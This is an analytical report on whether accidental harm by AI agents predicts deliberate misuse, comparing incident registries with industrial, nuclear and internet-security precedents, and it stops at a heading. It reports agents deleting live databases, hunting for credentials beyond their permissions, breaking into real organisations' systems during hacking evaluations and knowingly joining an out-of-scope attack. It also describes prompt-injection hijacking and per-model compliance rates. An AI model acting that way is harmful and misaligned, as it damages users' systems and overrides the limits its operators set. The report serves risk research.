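# AI Agent Accidents as Early Warnings of Deliberate Misuse

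## What the forecasting idea claims

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running commands or sending mail, and acts on the results. Since 2025, agents working for people who meant no harm have deleted databases, published software that nobody asked for and entered computer systems outside their task. Some people would like to do those things deliberately. The forecasting idea is that once agents begin to cause a certain kind of damage by mistake, someone will soon be able to cause it easily on purpose, so a good record of accidents would serve as a warning. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* already treats recent agent accidents as warning signs. Whether they warn of deliberate misuse depends on a series of inferences, several of which are weak.

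### How a mistake reaches a real system

A chatbot can give bad advice, but a person has to carry it out. An agent can act directly through tools, which are small programs that the model calls by writing out a request. Tools can run commands on a computer, delete mail or sign a payment. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple version of an agent. The model receives standing instructions, the user's task and a description of each tool, and replies with one action. The surrounding program carries out the action and returns the result. This repeats until the model declares the task finished or reaches a limit on turns.

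An agent's tools determine what actions it can take, and its permissions determine which systems those actions can affect. An agent that can run database commands cannot damage a database without the password, but if it has the password and wrongly guesses which database is open, it can destroy real records. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes agent failures as failures of a whole system, in which the model's behaviour combines with credentials, tools and delegated authority. An agent may also seek permissions it was not given. Zenity Labs' *Agents can do destructive actions unprompted* suggests, as a hypothesis, that this happens because training rewards models for finishing tasks, so a coding agent that meets a login error may search for another key. Zenity sells agent security and has a commercial interest in the danger, but the hypothesis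 is plausible.

### What counts as an accident, and as a warning

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) defines an incident as an event involving the use of an agent that directly or indirectly causes harm, which includes theft as well as accidents. A benign agent failure is a narrower category, in which an agent does harm, or nearly does, although its operator meant none and no attacker had influenced it. The operator is whoever sets the agent to work. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) separates benign from malicious operators by intent alone, regardless of the size of the damage or the operator's ultimate responsibility. In one of its examples, an operator deploys an agent to stop customers from cancelling, and the agent finds that guilt-laden messages work and escalates to harassment. The operator is still benign in this sense because they intended no harm.

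*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) points out that intent comes in degrees. Negligence and reckless disregard of obvious danger fall between an unforeseeable mishap and a deliberate attack. A developer who knowingly gives an agent an unrestricted password is somewhere in that range. For forecasting, such cases still count as benign because nobody was trying to cause the damage, and the forecast is about what happens once somebody tries.

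Realized harm is harm that a real party suffered, as opposed to harm shown only to be possible. When researchers demonstrated that a crafted email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data, Kumar and colleagues classified the case as demonstrated because no source documented a customer who lost anything. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as when a live database rejects an agent's delete command. Few near misses become public. Of the registry's 38 records in which a generative AI system went wrong through its own actions with no adversary present, 34 involve realized harm.

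A leading indicator is a measure that both changes before the outcome of interest and improves predictions of it. A count of accidental deletions might rise six months before deliberate deletions become easy, but it would not improve predictions if a capability test (a controlled measurement of what a model can do) had already given the same forecast. A raw count also cannot show whether agents have become more dangerous or only more numerous. Telling the two apart requires a figure for exposure, the amount of agent use in which incidents could have occurred. Kumar and colleagues have no such figure and warn that their records cannot be used to calculate failure rates.

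Lead time is the interval between an accident and the first known deliberate version of it. If an accident happens in March and the first known attack follows in September, the lead time is six months. If that attack came the previous December, the lead time is minus three months. The true lead time may be shorter than it appears, because an earlier attack may have gone unreported.

### Two ways to do it on purpose

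A weaponized variant of an accident is the same kind of harm, done on purpose. The agent involved may be attacker-operated, meaning that a malicious person runs it against others, or hijacked, meaning that it belongs to a well-meaning user but an attacker has redirected it. Hijackers commonly use prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, defines agent hijacking in these terms. Chocron and colleagues class hijackings as unintentional harm because the operator is innocent, which suits their purpose of tracing agents to their owners. For forecasting, this report counts a hijacking as an attack because somebody did intend the harm.

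An accident provides different evidence about each variant. Suppose an agent has deleted its own user's files. A stranger who wants to delete those files with an attacker-operated agent must first get into the user's machine. The accident is no evidence that the stranger can do this, because the user's agent already had access. A stranger who hijacks the user's agent gains that access with it. The hijacker needs an agent that follows planted instructions, and an agent's tendency to make mistakes is a poor guide to whether it will follow them. Wang and colleagues rebuilt reported incidents as simulations and ran five current models through them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 26% of the sessions with no attacker and in none of 138 sessions with untrusted instructions, mostly prompt injections. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash the two rates were nearly the same, at 29% and 28%. Sonnet's resistance also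 depended on the route of attack. It caused harm in 62% of sessions where the attack came through a malicious or altered tool that the user had installed.

### Accidents during offensive tests

Some of the best-known accidents of 2026 involved agents that had been told to attack. Developers measure a model's hacking ability by telling it to break into a simulated target, and an accident occurs when it harms real systems instead. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three such cases, which the company found among 141,006 test runs. The models were told to retrieve a hidden piece of data in a fictional scenario and assured that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. They broke into the systems of three real organisations with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. The models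 kept their safety training but ran without the misuse filters and monitoring that accompany released versions. OpenAI (2026) had likewise left off its production filters before the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and had also made its models less likely to refuse hacking requests.

These events bear on misuse differently from a deletion during office work. The operator had asked for an attack, so the agents' willingness to attack was part of the set-up and doesn't prove that an ordinary product would comply. But the agents got into the victims' systems on their own, without being given passwords, which is much closer to what an attacker needs.

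Accounts differ on what state of mind, if any, to attribute to such agents. In July Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the misconfigured environment. In a later assessment, which added a fourth case, it concluded that its models had discounted evidence that their targets were real and had recklessly pressed on. The company still thinks such conduct is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to attack anything. METR, an outside evaluation group, describes agents that joined the Hugging Face attack while recognising that it was outside their task, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A record that grouped these break-ins with spoiled databases would mix evidence about skill with evidence about carelessness.

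### From one deletion to a forecast

Take an invented case. A developer at a small online shop asks an assistant to tidy a test database. The assistant finds a password in a settings file, connects and deletes every table. The password opened the live database, and the shop has lost its orders. Someone who accepts the forecasting idea now reasons as follows:

1. The agent deleted a live database.
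2. So agents of this kind can delete live databases.
3. So a person who wanted a live database deleted could get such an agent to do it.
4. So deliberate deletions of this kind will soon be easy, and some will happen.

Step 2 follows from step 1 if "can" refers to what the agent can do with its tools, its password and that settings file. There are four gaps in the last two steps.

The accident does not show that the model would obey a malicious request. The developer asked for a tidy-up, and a model that deletes the wrong tables by mistake may well refuse when a stranger asks it to ruin a shop. The accident is still relevant to misuse, because an attacker can disguise the purpose of a request or use an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without supervision from the company that built it. Attackers can misuse hosted models too. Chocron and colleagues cite an espionage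 campaign in which a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly thirty targets.

Nor does the accident show that an attacker could get the same permissions. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, offers a useful piece of notation for this. At any given attempt, the chance e of an effect outside the agent's approved scope is a product of two factors:

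e = a × b

Here a is the chance that the agent tries something out of scope, and b is the chance that the environment lets it succeed. One agent might try a forbidden deletion once in 1,000 attempts at a task, using a password that always works. Another might try once in ten, while access controls stop 99 of every 100 tries. Both delete something once in 1,000 attempts at a task, so counting accidents cannot distinguish them. Bouke cautions that the two factors do not cleanly separate agent from environment, because what an agent tries depends partly on what its environment offers.

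Deliberate misuse changes a and b differently depending on whether the attacker operates the agent or hijacks it. If the attacker operates the agent and the model complies, a rises towards 1, because the forbidden act is now the task. But b becomes the chance that an outsider gets through, which the shop's accident did not measure. If the attacker hijacks the agent, b stays roughly the same, and a becomes the chance that the agent follows planted instructions.

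An attacker also has to aim the harm. The assistant hit the live database because a settings file happened to point there, but an attacker wants to hit a particular shop's database, or a thousand shops' databases, on a chosen day. Repeating a harmful action looks easier than aiming it. Wang and colleagues took 208 sessions that had ended in harm, had the same model redo its choice at the harmful step, and classed only 14 as rare slips. However, those reruns kept the same trap in the same place, whereas an attacker would have to find the trap or build it.

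Finally, somebody has to gain from the misuse. Deleting a shop's orders harms the shop but benefits nobody, unless the attacker is a rival or a blackmailer who copied the data first. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* sorts its evidence about misbehaving agents into means, motive and opportunity. The same categories apply here, except that the motive is a person's rather than the agent's. The shop's accident is good evidence about means, weak evidence about opportunity and no evidence about motive. This is one reason to treat the likelihood of malicious use as a separate question, as Goldstein and Sastry do in *The PPOu Framework*.

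### Skill or careless permissions

Accidents provide realistic evidence because they happen in live systems, with real passwords and untidy files. They also happen in greater numbers than any laboratory would arrange. Wang and colleagues selected 199 reported incidents as suitable for reconstruction. Among these, incidents with no attacker rose from 13 reported in 2025 to 77 reported between January and October 2026, while those with an attacker rose from 50 to 59. Of the 72 incidents that caused real-world harm, 62 had no attacker. More agents were presumably in use in 2026, so the rise does not necessarily mean that each had become more dangerous, but it does provide more accidents to learn from.

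Accidents may also expose behaviour that nobody thought to test. Kumar and colleagues examined InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents, and found that every case contains an instruction planted by an attacker, so none would catch an agent that goes wrong without an attacker's involvement. Anthropic concedes that its pre-release tests did not anticipate its own incidents. It had never run a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted bounds. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that the abilities its models had shown in simulated networks carry over to real ones. That finding is important, but it confirms test results rather than revealing something the tests missed, so it supports the case for treating accidents as a separate indicator less than one might expect.

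The argument against the forecasting idea is that accidents may take little skill. A one-line script can delete a database if it has the password. If most accidents are like that, they measure how carelessly people grant permissions and can't be used alone to forecast what attackers will be able to do. There is good evidence that many are. Bouke audited 22 incident reports and found that in 20 the environment had allowed an out-of-scope effect, although the true share is probably lower because blocked attempts seldom make the news. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, differences between the rebuilt incidents explained 75% of the variation in harm, and differences between models explained 2%. All five models were recent, so the comparison can't show what a large jump in ability would do. Hoffmann also found only a weak link between harm and model capability, though the sample extends well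 beyond agents to single-purpose systems.

More capable models may cause fewer accidents. In one reported case, an agent mistakenly transferred $441,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet. Llama-3.1-8B, a small older model, repeated the error in simulation, but the five recent models did not. If better models make fewer such mistakes, accidents could become rarer just as deliberate misuse became easier, and anyone tracking accidents would wrongly conclude that the risk of misuse was falling.

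The objection is strongest when the act is easy. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of 44 cases in which agents knowingly went against their users' intentions, scores each case partly by how hard it would have been for a human to achieve the same thing. By that standard, a break-in through a previously unknown software flaw, as at Hugging Face, is evidence of skill, but the shop's deletion is not. Careless permissions are still worth counting because a hijacker can use them too. A rise in accidental deletions might mean only that more agents hold passwords they should not have, but that would be reason enough to expect more damaging hijackings. The warning would be serious for agents built on DeepSeek-V4-Flash but would matter much less for those built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, unless the attack came through an installed tool.

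## Predicting large accidents from small ones in other fields

Safety engineers have tried for almost a century to forecast rare disasters from common mishaps. They have had some success, mostly where the small events could physically have grown into the large one and where someone recorded the hours worked or the number of machines running. But their methods assume that nobody is trying to cause the disaster, which isn't true of deliberate misuse of AI agents.

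### Heinrich's triangle

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published a textbook on preventing industrial accidents. He estimated that for every accident that causes a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. He based this ratio on about 50,000 incidents, according to *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018). Safety managers usually draw the ratio as a triangle, with the single major injury at the top.

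Heinrich's triangle can be used to forecast large accidents from small ones only if both have the same causes, an assumption called the common-cause hypothesis. A worker who slips on an oily floor may bruise an elbow or fracture their skull, depending on luck. If that is typical, minor accidents are a large sample of the process that occasionally kills people. But if a factory has 300 harmless slips for every serious injury, and the serious injuries all come from an old boiler, mopping the floors will not prevent them. Most efforts to collect near misses, including aviation's confidential reporting system, rely on the common-cause hypothesis.

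Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, tried to find the original research and could not. Dan Petersen, who co-wrote a later edition of the textbook, told Manuele that he and his co-author had worked only from the earlier editions. Nobody can now check how Heinrich gathered his cases or decided which injuries were major. Manuele also rejects the belief that cutting the number of accidents cuts severe injuries by the same proportion. Small accidents could still carry some information about large ones even if the two do not fall in proportion.

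Manuele also criticized what investigators write down. Heinrich attributed 88% of accidents to unsafe acts by workers and advised investigators to stop at the first cause that was easy to prevent. After reviewing more than 1,700 investigation reports, Manuele concluded that most of the problems came from how managers had designed the work. Records of agent accidents can have the same flaw. An entry that gives the cause as "the model ran the wrong command" omits the password that allowed the command to run.

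### Do small and large accidents share causes?

Researchers disagree about whether small accidents predict large ones. *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007) studied Dutch trains that had passed signals at danger and found the same pattern of causes in accidents and near misses. Yorio and Moore cite other work that found distinct causes for mild and severe accidents, and a healthcare study that found no fixed ratio between the two.

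Some of this disagreement is about what counts as the same cause. Manuele quotes an old safety manual on 91,773 injuries reported in Pennsylvania in 1953. Hazardous physical conditions contributed to 92% of the nonfatal injuries and 94% of the fatal ones. But that category includes both a loose stair tread and a leaking gas main, and with categories that broad, almost any two sets of accidents will appear to share causes.

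Yorio and Moore followed 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012 and tested whether a mine's less serious incidents in one year predicted a fatal accident there the next year. They did not address causes. At least one person died in 668 of the mine-years studied. The table shows the factor by which each additional incident multiplied the odds of a death the following year, before and after adjusting for hours worked and the other kinds of incident.

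| Incident in the previous year | Considered alone | After allowing for hours and other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted workdays | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Injury needing medical treatment only | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event with no injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Most of the effect that seems to support Heinrich in the first column disappears in the second. Mines where people work more hours have more accidents of every kind, so much of the apparent link between minor injuries and serious accidents came from the amount of work being done. Without a comparable measure of exposure for AI agents, a raw count of their accidents has the same limitation as the figures in the first column.

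In the mining data, a reportable event with no injury is typically a roof fall, fire, explosion or hoist failure that happened to hurt nobody. These events still predicted deaths slightly after the adjustment, while ordinary injuries did not. This suggests that how closely an event's mechanism resembles that of a fatal accident matters more than how much harm the event did. If the same holds for agents, one blocked attempt to delete a company's live records should count for more than a great many spreadsheet errors. The study does not show that preventing the lesser events would have prevented deaths, because a badly run mine might have more of both.

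### How the nuclear regulator scores a close call

On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, and the reactor began to lose cooling water. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission record *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1*, about 25 minutes passed before an operator realised what had happened and closed a second valve behind the first. The plant was running at only 9% power, and the core survived. An engineer at the company that built the reactor later warned that operators needed clearer instructions, but nobody passed the warning on. In March 1979, thirteen months after the warning, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators did not recognise the problem in time, and part of the core melted.

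The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor program that summer. A precursor here is an event that could have led to core damage if certain other things had also gone wrong. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) explains that the program had an unusual advantage from the start. The law already required plants to report safety failures in a standard format, and the NRC kept inspectors at every site, so almost every reportable failure was reported.

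The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes how the program selects events. A contractor, Idaho National Laboratory, reads the plants' reports and keeps any event that meets at least one criterion, such as an emergency shutdown with complications, a loss of outside power or a failed safety system. It also keeps events that the plant itself rated above a risk threshold, and any that an experienced reviewer thinks could have led to core damage. NRC analysts then study the remaining events. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), plants filed 165 reports in 2024. The screening removed 141, and nine of the remaining 24 proved to be precursors. The NRC added a tenth found through an inspection.

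To score an event, an analyst uses a computer model of the plant. The model contains event trees, diagrams that start from a disturbance and branch each time a safety system either works or fails. Some branches end in core damage. The analyst marks whatever failed during the event as failed and leaves everything else at its usual failure rate. The software draws these rates from databases of human and equipment performance, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* explains. The analyst then adds up the probabilities of the branches that end in core damage. The total is the conditional core damage probability, the chance of core damage given that the event occurred.

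Plant staff sometimes find broken safety equipment even though no disturbance has required its use. The analyst then calculates how much the failure raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. The usual threshold for a precursor is one in a million for both disturbances and broken equipment, although some plants have a higher threshold for disturbances. The NRC calls an event significant at one in a thousand.

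### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A storm cuts a plant off from the electricity grid while one of its two emergency generators is broken. For the core to overheat, the other generator must fail (a probability of 0.02), a steam-driven cooling pump must fail (0.05) and the crew must be unable to restore power in time (0.1). The storm and the broken generator have already happened, so the analyst treats both as certain:

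1 × 1 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0001

That is one chance in 10,000. A real model would add many other paths to the same outcome.

A second plant finds that one of its two generators could not have started at any time in the past six months. The grid never failed in that period, but it had a 0.02 chance of doing so. With one generator dead, the plant would have lost all backup power if the other failed (0.02). With both in order, both would have had to fail (0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004). The increase in risk is therefore:

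0.02 × (0.02 − 0.0004) × 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.000002

This is two in a million, just above the threshold. If a third plant has an event that scores eight in a million and nothing else happens that year, the three scores add up to 110 in a million.

The NRC then divides the sum by the number of reactor-years, one reactor-year being one reactor running for one year. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* puts the number of American reactors under NRC oversight at 95. If all of them ran all year, the index would be:

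0.00011 ÷ 95 ≈ 0.0000012 per reactor-year

This is roughly the number of core-damage accidents per reactor that the year's events would have caused, on average, over many repetitions. If a fault went unnoticed for several years, the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2018 Annual Report* (2019) counts its score in each full year that it existed, as well as in the year it was discovered.

In the example, the storm is only one of three precursors but accounts for about nine tenths of the index. The real data are also lopsided, with two of the 74 precursors that the NRC identified from 2015 to 2024 accounting for about 65% of the total risk. A simple count would weight all 74 equally. Incident lists that give every agent accident one row have the same weakness, and correcting it would require something like an event tree for agents, with measured failure rates at each branch.

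In 1990, even the nuclear program scored 28 precursors but set aside another 53 potentially significant events because analysts lacked the information or a practical way to model them. Sattison warns against inferring overall trends from the program's reports up to 1997, because the selection rules and models kept changing. Anyone who starts counting agent accidents now should expect the same problem with trends, since the products change every few months and reporters are still deciding what counts as an accident.

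### Why attackers break the arithmetic

The probabilities in the example are for chance failures. Multiplying them makes sense because a generator, a pump and a repair crew rarely all fail at once. If someone could cause all three failures on purpose, the combined probability would rise from 1 in 10,000 to near certainty. The NRC's precursor program does not evaluate security-related reports. A separate inspection program covers plant security and has its own *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*.

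An attacker can also choose the weakest target they can find, so their success rate can be much higher than the accident rate, which is an average over all targets. In a hypothetical group of 100 online shops whose agents can reach a live database, two have careless permissions. A destructive command would succeed half the time at those two and once in 1,000 tries at the other 98. If agents' mistakes are spread evenly across the shops, about 1.1% of stray commands do damage. An attacker who can tell the shops apart picks one of the careless two and succeeds 50% of the time.

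Suppose one of those two careless shops then tightens its permissions. The attacker moves to the other and still succeeds half the time. But the share of stray commands that do damage falls to 0.6%, so anyone judging the danger by accident figures would conclude that it had nearly halved.

Repetition also helps attackers. A method that works in 1% of independent attempts has a 95% chance of working at least once in 300. An attacker who finds a working method can reuse it on everyone with the same software, whereas nobody directs accidents at similar victims.

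Attackers can also use faults that chance events have not triggered. The NRC found that in 23 of the 90 precursors from 2009 to 2018 that involved faulty equipment or procedures, the fault had existed for at least ten years. An accident model rightly gives a dormant fault a low score if only a rare coincidence would expose it, but that score would be a poor guide to the risk if someone went looking for the fault.

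Accident records are still useful against attackers, because an accident proves that a path exists. Sattison notes that when analysts cannot place a noteworthy event on their models, the models may be inadequate. Security teams can learn from agent accidents in the same way. If an assistant accidentally gets from a test folder into a live database, that route is open, even if the designers believed it was closed. A person with the same access who tries to get through should succeed at least as often as the agent does by mistake, so the accident rate is roughly a minimum for that person's success rate.

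The reply is sound, but it depends heavily on having "the same access", which an outsider usually lacks. Accidents can also reveal paths for defenders to add to their list, but defenders can't rule out a path just because it has caused no accidents. For example, nobody forges a digital signature by accident, so the absence of accidental forgeries doesn't show how hard forgery is.

### Internet routing: leaks and hijacks

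In computing, accidents and attacks have sometimes had much the same effect. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, each of which announces to its neighbours which addresses it can deliver traffic to. For most of the internet's history, the neighbours accepted these announcements without checking them. On 25 April 1997, a faulty router in an American network with the number AS7007 announced itself as the best route to a large part of the internet. Other networks sent it their traffic, which it failed to pass on, and the disruption lasted for hours.

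On 24 February 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube within Pakistan, on government orders, by announcing a false route to it. The announcement accidentally leaked abroad, and much of the world lost YouTube for about two hours.

Deliberate hijackers were active between those two dates. In 2006 Anirudh Ramachandran and Nick Feamster, of Georgia Tech, published evidence from 2004 and 2005 that spammers were briefly taking over blocks of internet addresses to send mail. AS7007 therefore came about seven years before these hijackings, and the YouTube outage came three or more years after them. Later hijackers stole money. In 2014 researchers at Dell SecureWorks described one who had diverted the work of cryptocurrency miners and earned about $83,000. In April 2018 thieves diverted traffic meant for an Amazon service and took about $150,000 from users of MyEtherWallet, a website for managing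 cryptocurrency.

There is little sign that attackers needed the accidents to learn of the weakness. Steven Bellovin of Bell Laboratories had described in 1989 how false routing information could divert traffic. AS7007 did demonstrate how far one false announcement could spread, and the YouTube outage made the problem famous. In August 2008 two researchers, Anton Kapela and Alex Pilosov, explained at a hacker conference how an attacker could divert traffic, read it and send it on without causing an outage the victim would notice. That was more useful to a spy than anything the accidents had shown, since both accidents had caused obvious disruption.

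The timing of the thefts seems to have depended mainly on the reward. Bitcoin did not exist until 2009, and cryptocurrency gave hijackers something they could steal within minutes and keep. An analyst in 1997 could have correctly predicted that somebody would one day do on purpose what AS7007 had done by mistake, but could not have determined from the accident whether to expect it in 1998 or 2018.

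### Worms: the Morris case

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. The earliest accident with one happened to John Shoch and Jon Hupp, researchers at Xerox who wrote worms to put idle office computers to work. They reported in 1982 that they had left a small worm running overnight and returned in the morning to find dozens of machines crashed.

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm that reached perhaps 6,000 computers, by a common estimate about a tenth of the internet. It copied itself onto the same machines so many times that they slowed to a halt. Morris had not intended the overload, but he had intended the worm to enter other people's computers without permission, and a court convicted him. Because he built the worm to break in, his case is closer to the break-ins during offensive tests in 2026 than to a shop assistant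 deleting the wrong tables.

Eleven months later, in October 1989, someone released a worm into a network that NASA used. It displayed an anti-nuclear slogan and made it look as if users' files were being deleted. In July 2001 the Code Red worm infected more than 350,000 servers and programmed them to flood the White House website with traffic. Whoever wrote the 1989 worm may have taken the idea from Morris, but could not have reused his program, which ran on a different operating system. By the time of Code Red, attackers had a decade of published security research to draw on. If attackers learned anything from the Morris worm, it was probably that a single program could disable much of the internet in a night.

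Even the lead time is uncertain, because it depends on what counts as the first deliberate version. It is eleven months if the 1989 worm counts, and nearly thirteen years if only a worm on the scale of Code Red does. It is negative if viruses count, which also copy themselves but need a person to run an infected program, because the Jerusalem virus, discovered in 1987, was already deleting programs on personal computers. Anyone comparing agent accidents with attacks has to make a similar choice about what counts as the same harm, and should make it before looking at the dates.

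Defenders learned from the Morris worm. Within weeks, the US Defense Department had funded a team at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate responses to similar emergencies. Such responses make the record harder to interpret, because if defenders fix the weakness an accident exposes, the attack may never come and the warning will look like a false alarm. These cases are also famous partly because attacks followed them. Networks often leak routes by mistake, and a fair test of whether accidents predict attacks would have to include the many leaks that no attacker is known to have imitated.

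## What incident databases record about agents

A fair test of whether agent accidents predict attacks needs a list of accidents that were not selected because they were famous or because attacks followed. Several organisations keep general lists of AI incidents, and in late 2026 two research groups published catalogs of agent incidents. These records are enough to show what kinds of damage agents do by mistake, but not how often they do it, and they seldom include the permissions that made the damage possible.

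### The general databases

The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, has collected public reports of harm from AI since 2020. It held over 750 incidents at the time of *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), and by November 2026 its numbering had passed 1,800. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the editors' rules. A report is a source document, such as a news story or a court filing. An incident is the editors' short account of one event, to which they attach every report about it. An event qualifies if an AI system played an important part in an alleged harm or near harm, and editors do not rule on whether the allegation is true. To judge whether the system's part was important, they ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it.

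Each record lists the system's developer, its deployer, the parties harmed, the systems involved, a date and a description of about 500 characters. One record on the AI Incident Database's *AI agent system users* page concerns a Claude Opus 5 coding agent that reset a live database in July 2026 while repairing a personal project. The record's fields list Anthropic as the developer and a Reddit user as the deployer. The most useful fact for a forecast is that the user had given the agent access to the live database, but this appears only in the free-text description, so nobody can reliably count the records in which an agent had such access.

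Some of the editors' rules work better for archiving harm than for forecasting misuse. The deployer is whoever put the system to work, whether an innocent user or an attacker. Editors can label an event as misuse, failure or a security problem, but the labels are optional and overlap. A near harm counts only if something independent of the system prevented the damage. If an agent's own permission check stops it from deleting a company's records, the attempt usually won't qualify, although a forecaster would need to count such attempts to estimate how often agents make them.

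Lead times are also hard to calculate from this database. If editors cannot establish an event's date, they may use the date of a lawsuit or of the first public report instead. By default, they also exclude attacks that researchers have demonstrated without causing harm, so the first deliberate version of an accident may be missing. Yet Hoffmann found in 2025 that most attacks on AI systems in the database took place in experiments, which suggests that editors have not always applied this rule. The AI Incident Database also gives the Hugging Face break-in the same "AI agent systems" tag as the accidental deletion of a company founder's files, so a count by tag would mix offensive tests with ordinary work.

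The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs the AI Incidents Monitor, which is much larger and mostly automatic. Its software groups news articles about the same event, and an AI system explains why each event counts as an incident or a hazard, meaning something that could plausibly lead to harm. Labels cover the type of harm, the people affected and the system's level of autonomy. The monitor had recorded about 19,565 incidents and hazards by early December 2026. The OECD's *Studies Warn of Security and Transparency Risks in AI Agents* (2026), an entry from February 2026, classes news coverage of some research as a hazard, although nobody had come to harm. A later entry also classes a precautionary warning about agents' access to data as a hazard. Because the monitor includes such warnings, an analyst who used its entries on agents to predict misuse would partly be counting other people's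 predictions.

People select and describe the events in AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) from public sources. Its entries cover controversies as well as harm and are labeled by risk, harm, sector, system and governance. According to Kumar and colleagues, neither AIAAIC nor the OECD monitor requires an account of how an agent's tools and authority produced the outcome.

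The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses language models to classify reports from the AI Incident Database along five sets of categories, according to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). The tracker's team compared eight models with expert reviewers in a pilot study. Because the tracker collects no events of its own, finding the same trend in both sources is not independent confirmation. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* distinguishes ten types of harm and scores severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), so an incident that ruins a company can be given more weight than one that wastes an afternoon. The nuclear regulator's score instead reflects how close an event came to disaster, whereas on the tracker's scale an agent that narrowly failed to wipe a hospital's records would have caused negligible harm.

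### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells agent-security products, published their registry in September 2026 to fill some of these gaps. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, academic demonstrations and court records, and found 602 candidates. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026. Each record needed a source the researchers could open and a word-for-word quotation supporting it. They set aside another 52 leads that had neither. One person assigned the labels, and a second checked them all but could see the first's choices, so the study can't measure how often two people would independently agree.

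The registry's main advance is its separate labels for who acted, how the event became public and whether a real party suffered harm. An AI agent acted in 380 records. In 69 the AI system was the target, in 36 a person acted on its output, and in two someone only obtained a response from it. The next table shows how the events became public.

| How the event became public | Records | Records with realized harm |
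|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw that someone disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Demonstration by researchers | 86 | 3 |

Accidents seem to become public mainly when they hurt someone, whereas researchers look for flaws and publish them before anyone is hurt. This affects any comparison of dates. Suppose researchers demonstrate an attack in March, an agent does the same damage by mistake in June, and a criminal does it in December. The accident's lead time over deliberate misuse is minus three months if the demonstration counts as the first deliberate version, and six months if only realized harm counts. A forecaster can apply either rule consistently to the registry because realized harm has its own label. The registry also has separate records for a flaw and its later exploitation if the exploitation has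 its own source and raises a separate question of harm.

Of the 92 failures with no adversary, only the 38 agent failures mentioned earlier are relevant for this purpose. Another 44 involve physical machines that do not use generative AI, and in the remaining ten the AI system did not itself take the action. Thirty-eight is a small number to forecast from, especially once the failures are split by type of damage and by month.

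The registry's figures on autonomy show why Kumar and colleagues warn against treating its counts as failure rates. In the 336 records where a generative system acted, realized harm occurred in 8% of those involving simple assistants and 54% of those involving fully autonomous agents. But the two groups contain different types of events. Of the 83 assistant records, 76 are disclosed flaws or demonstrations, which rarely involve harm, while more than half of the records on fully autonomous agents are attacks or accidents in real use. When the researchers gave each group in the full catalog the same mix of event types, the figures became 42% and 45%, so the apparent relationship mostly disappeared, as it did for minor injuries in the mining study.

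One independent security-research website is the first source for 75 of those 336 records, and leaving it out raises the share with realized harm from 24% to 31%. Companies that publish their flaws look worse than companies that don't. A single record may cover one victim or an entire malware campaign.

Even a registry designed for agents lacks much of what a misuse forecast needs:

| Information | General databases | Agent Incident Registry |
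|---|---|---|
| Whether an adversary was involved | Often only in the description | Yes |
| Whether harm was realized | Varies by database | Yes |
| What tools the agent had access to | Only in the description, if at all | Unknown for all 487 records |
| Whether a safeguard held | Only in the description, if at all | Unknown for 390 records |
| Whether anyone could undo the damage | Only in the description, if at all | Too sparse to analyse |
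| How much people were using agents | No | No |

A better form would not fill most of these gaps, because the public sources leave the information out. Without it, a forecaster can't separate how often an agent tries something out of scope from how often its environment lets it succeed, which are the two factors in Bouke's formula.

### Accidents and attacks in the ROGUE-AI catalog

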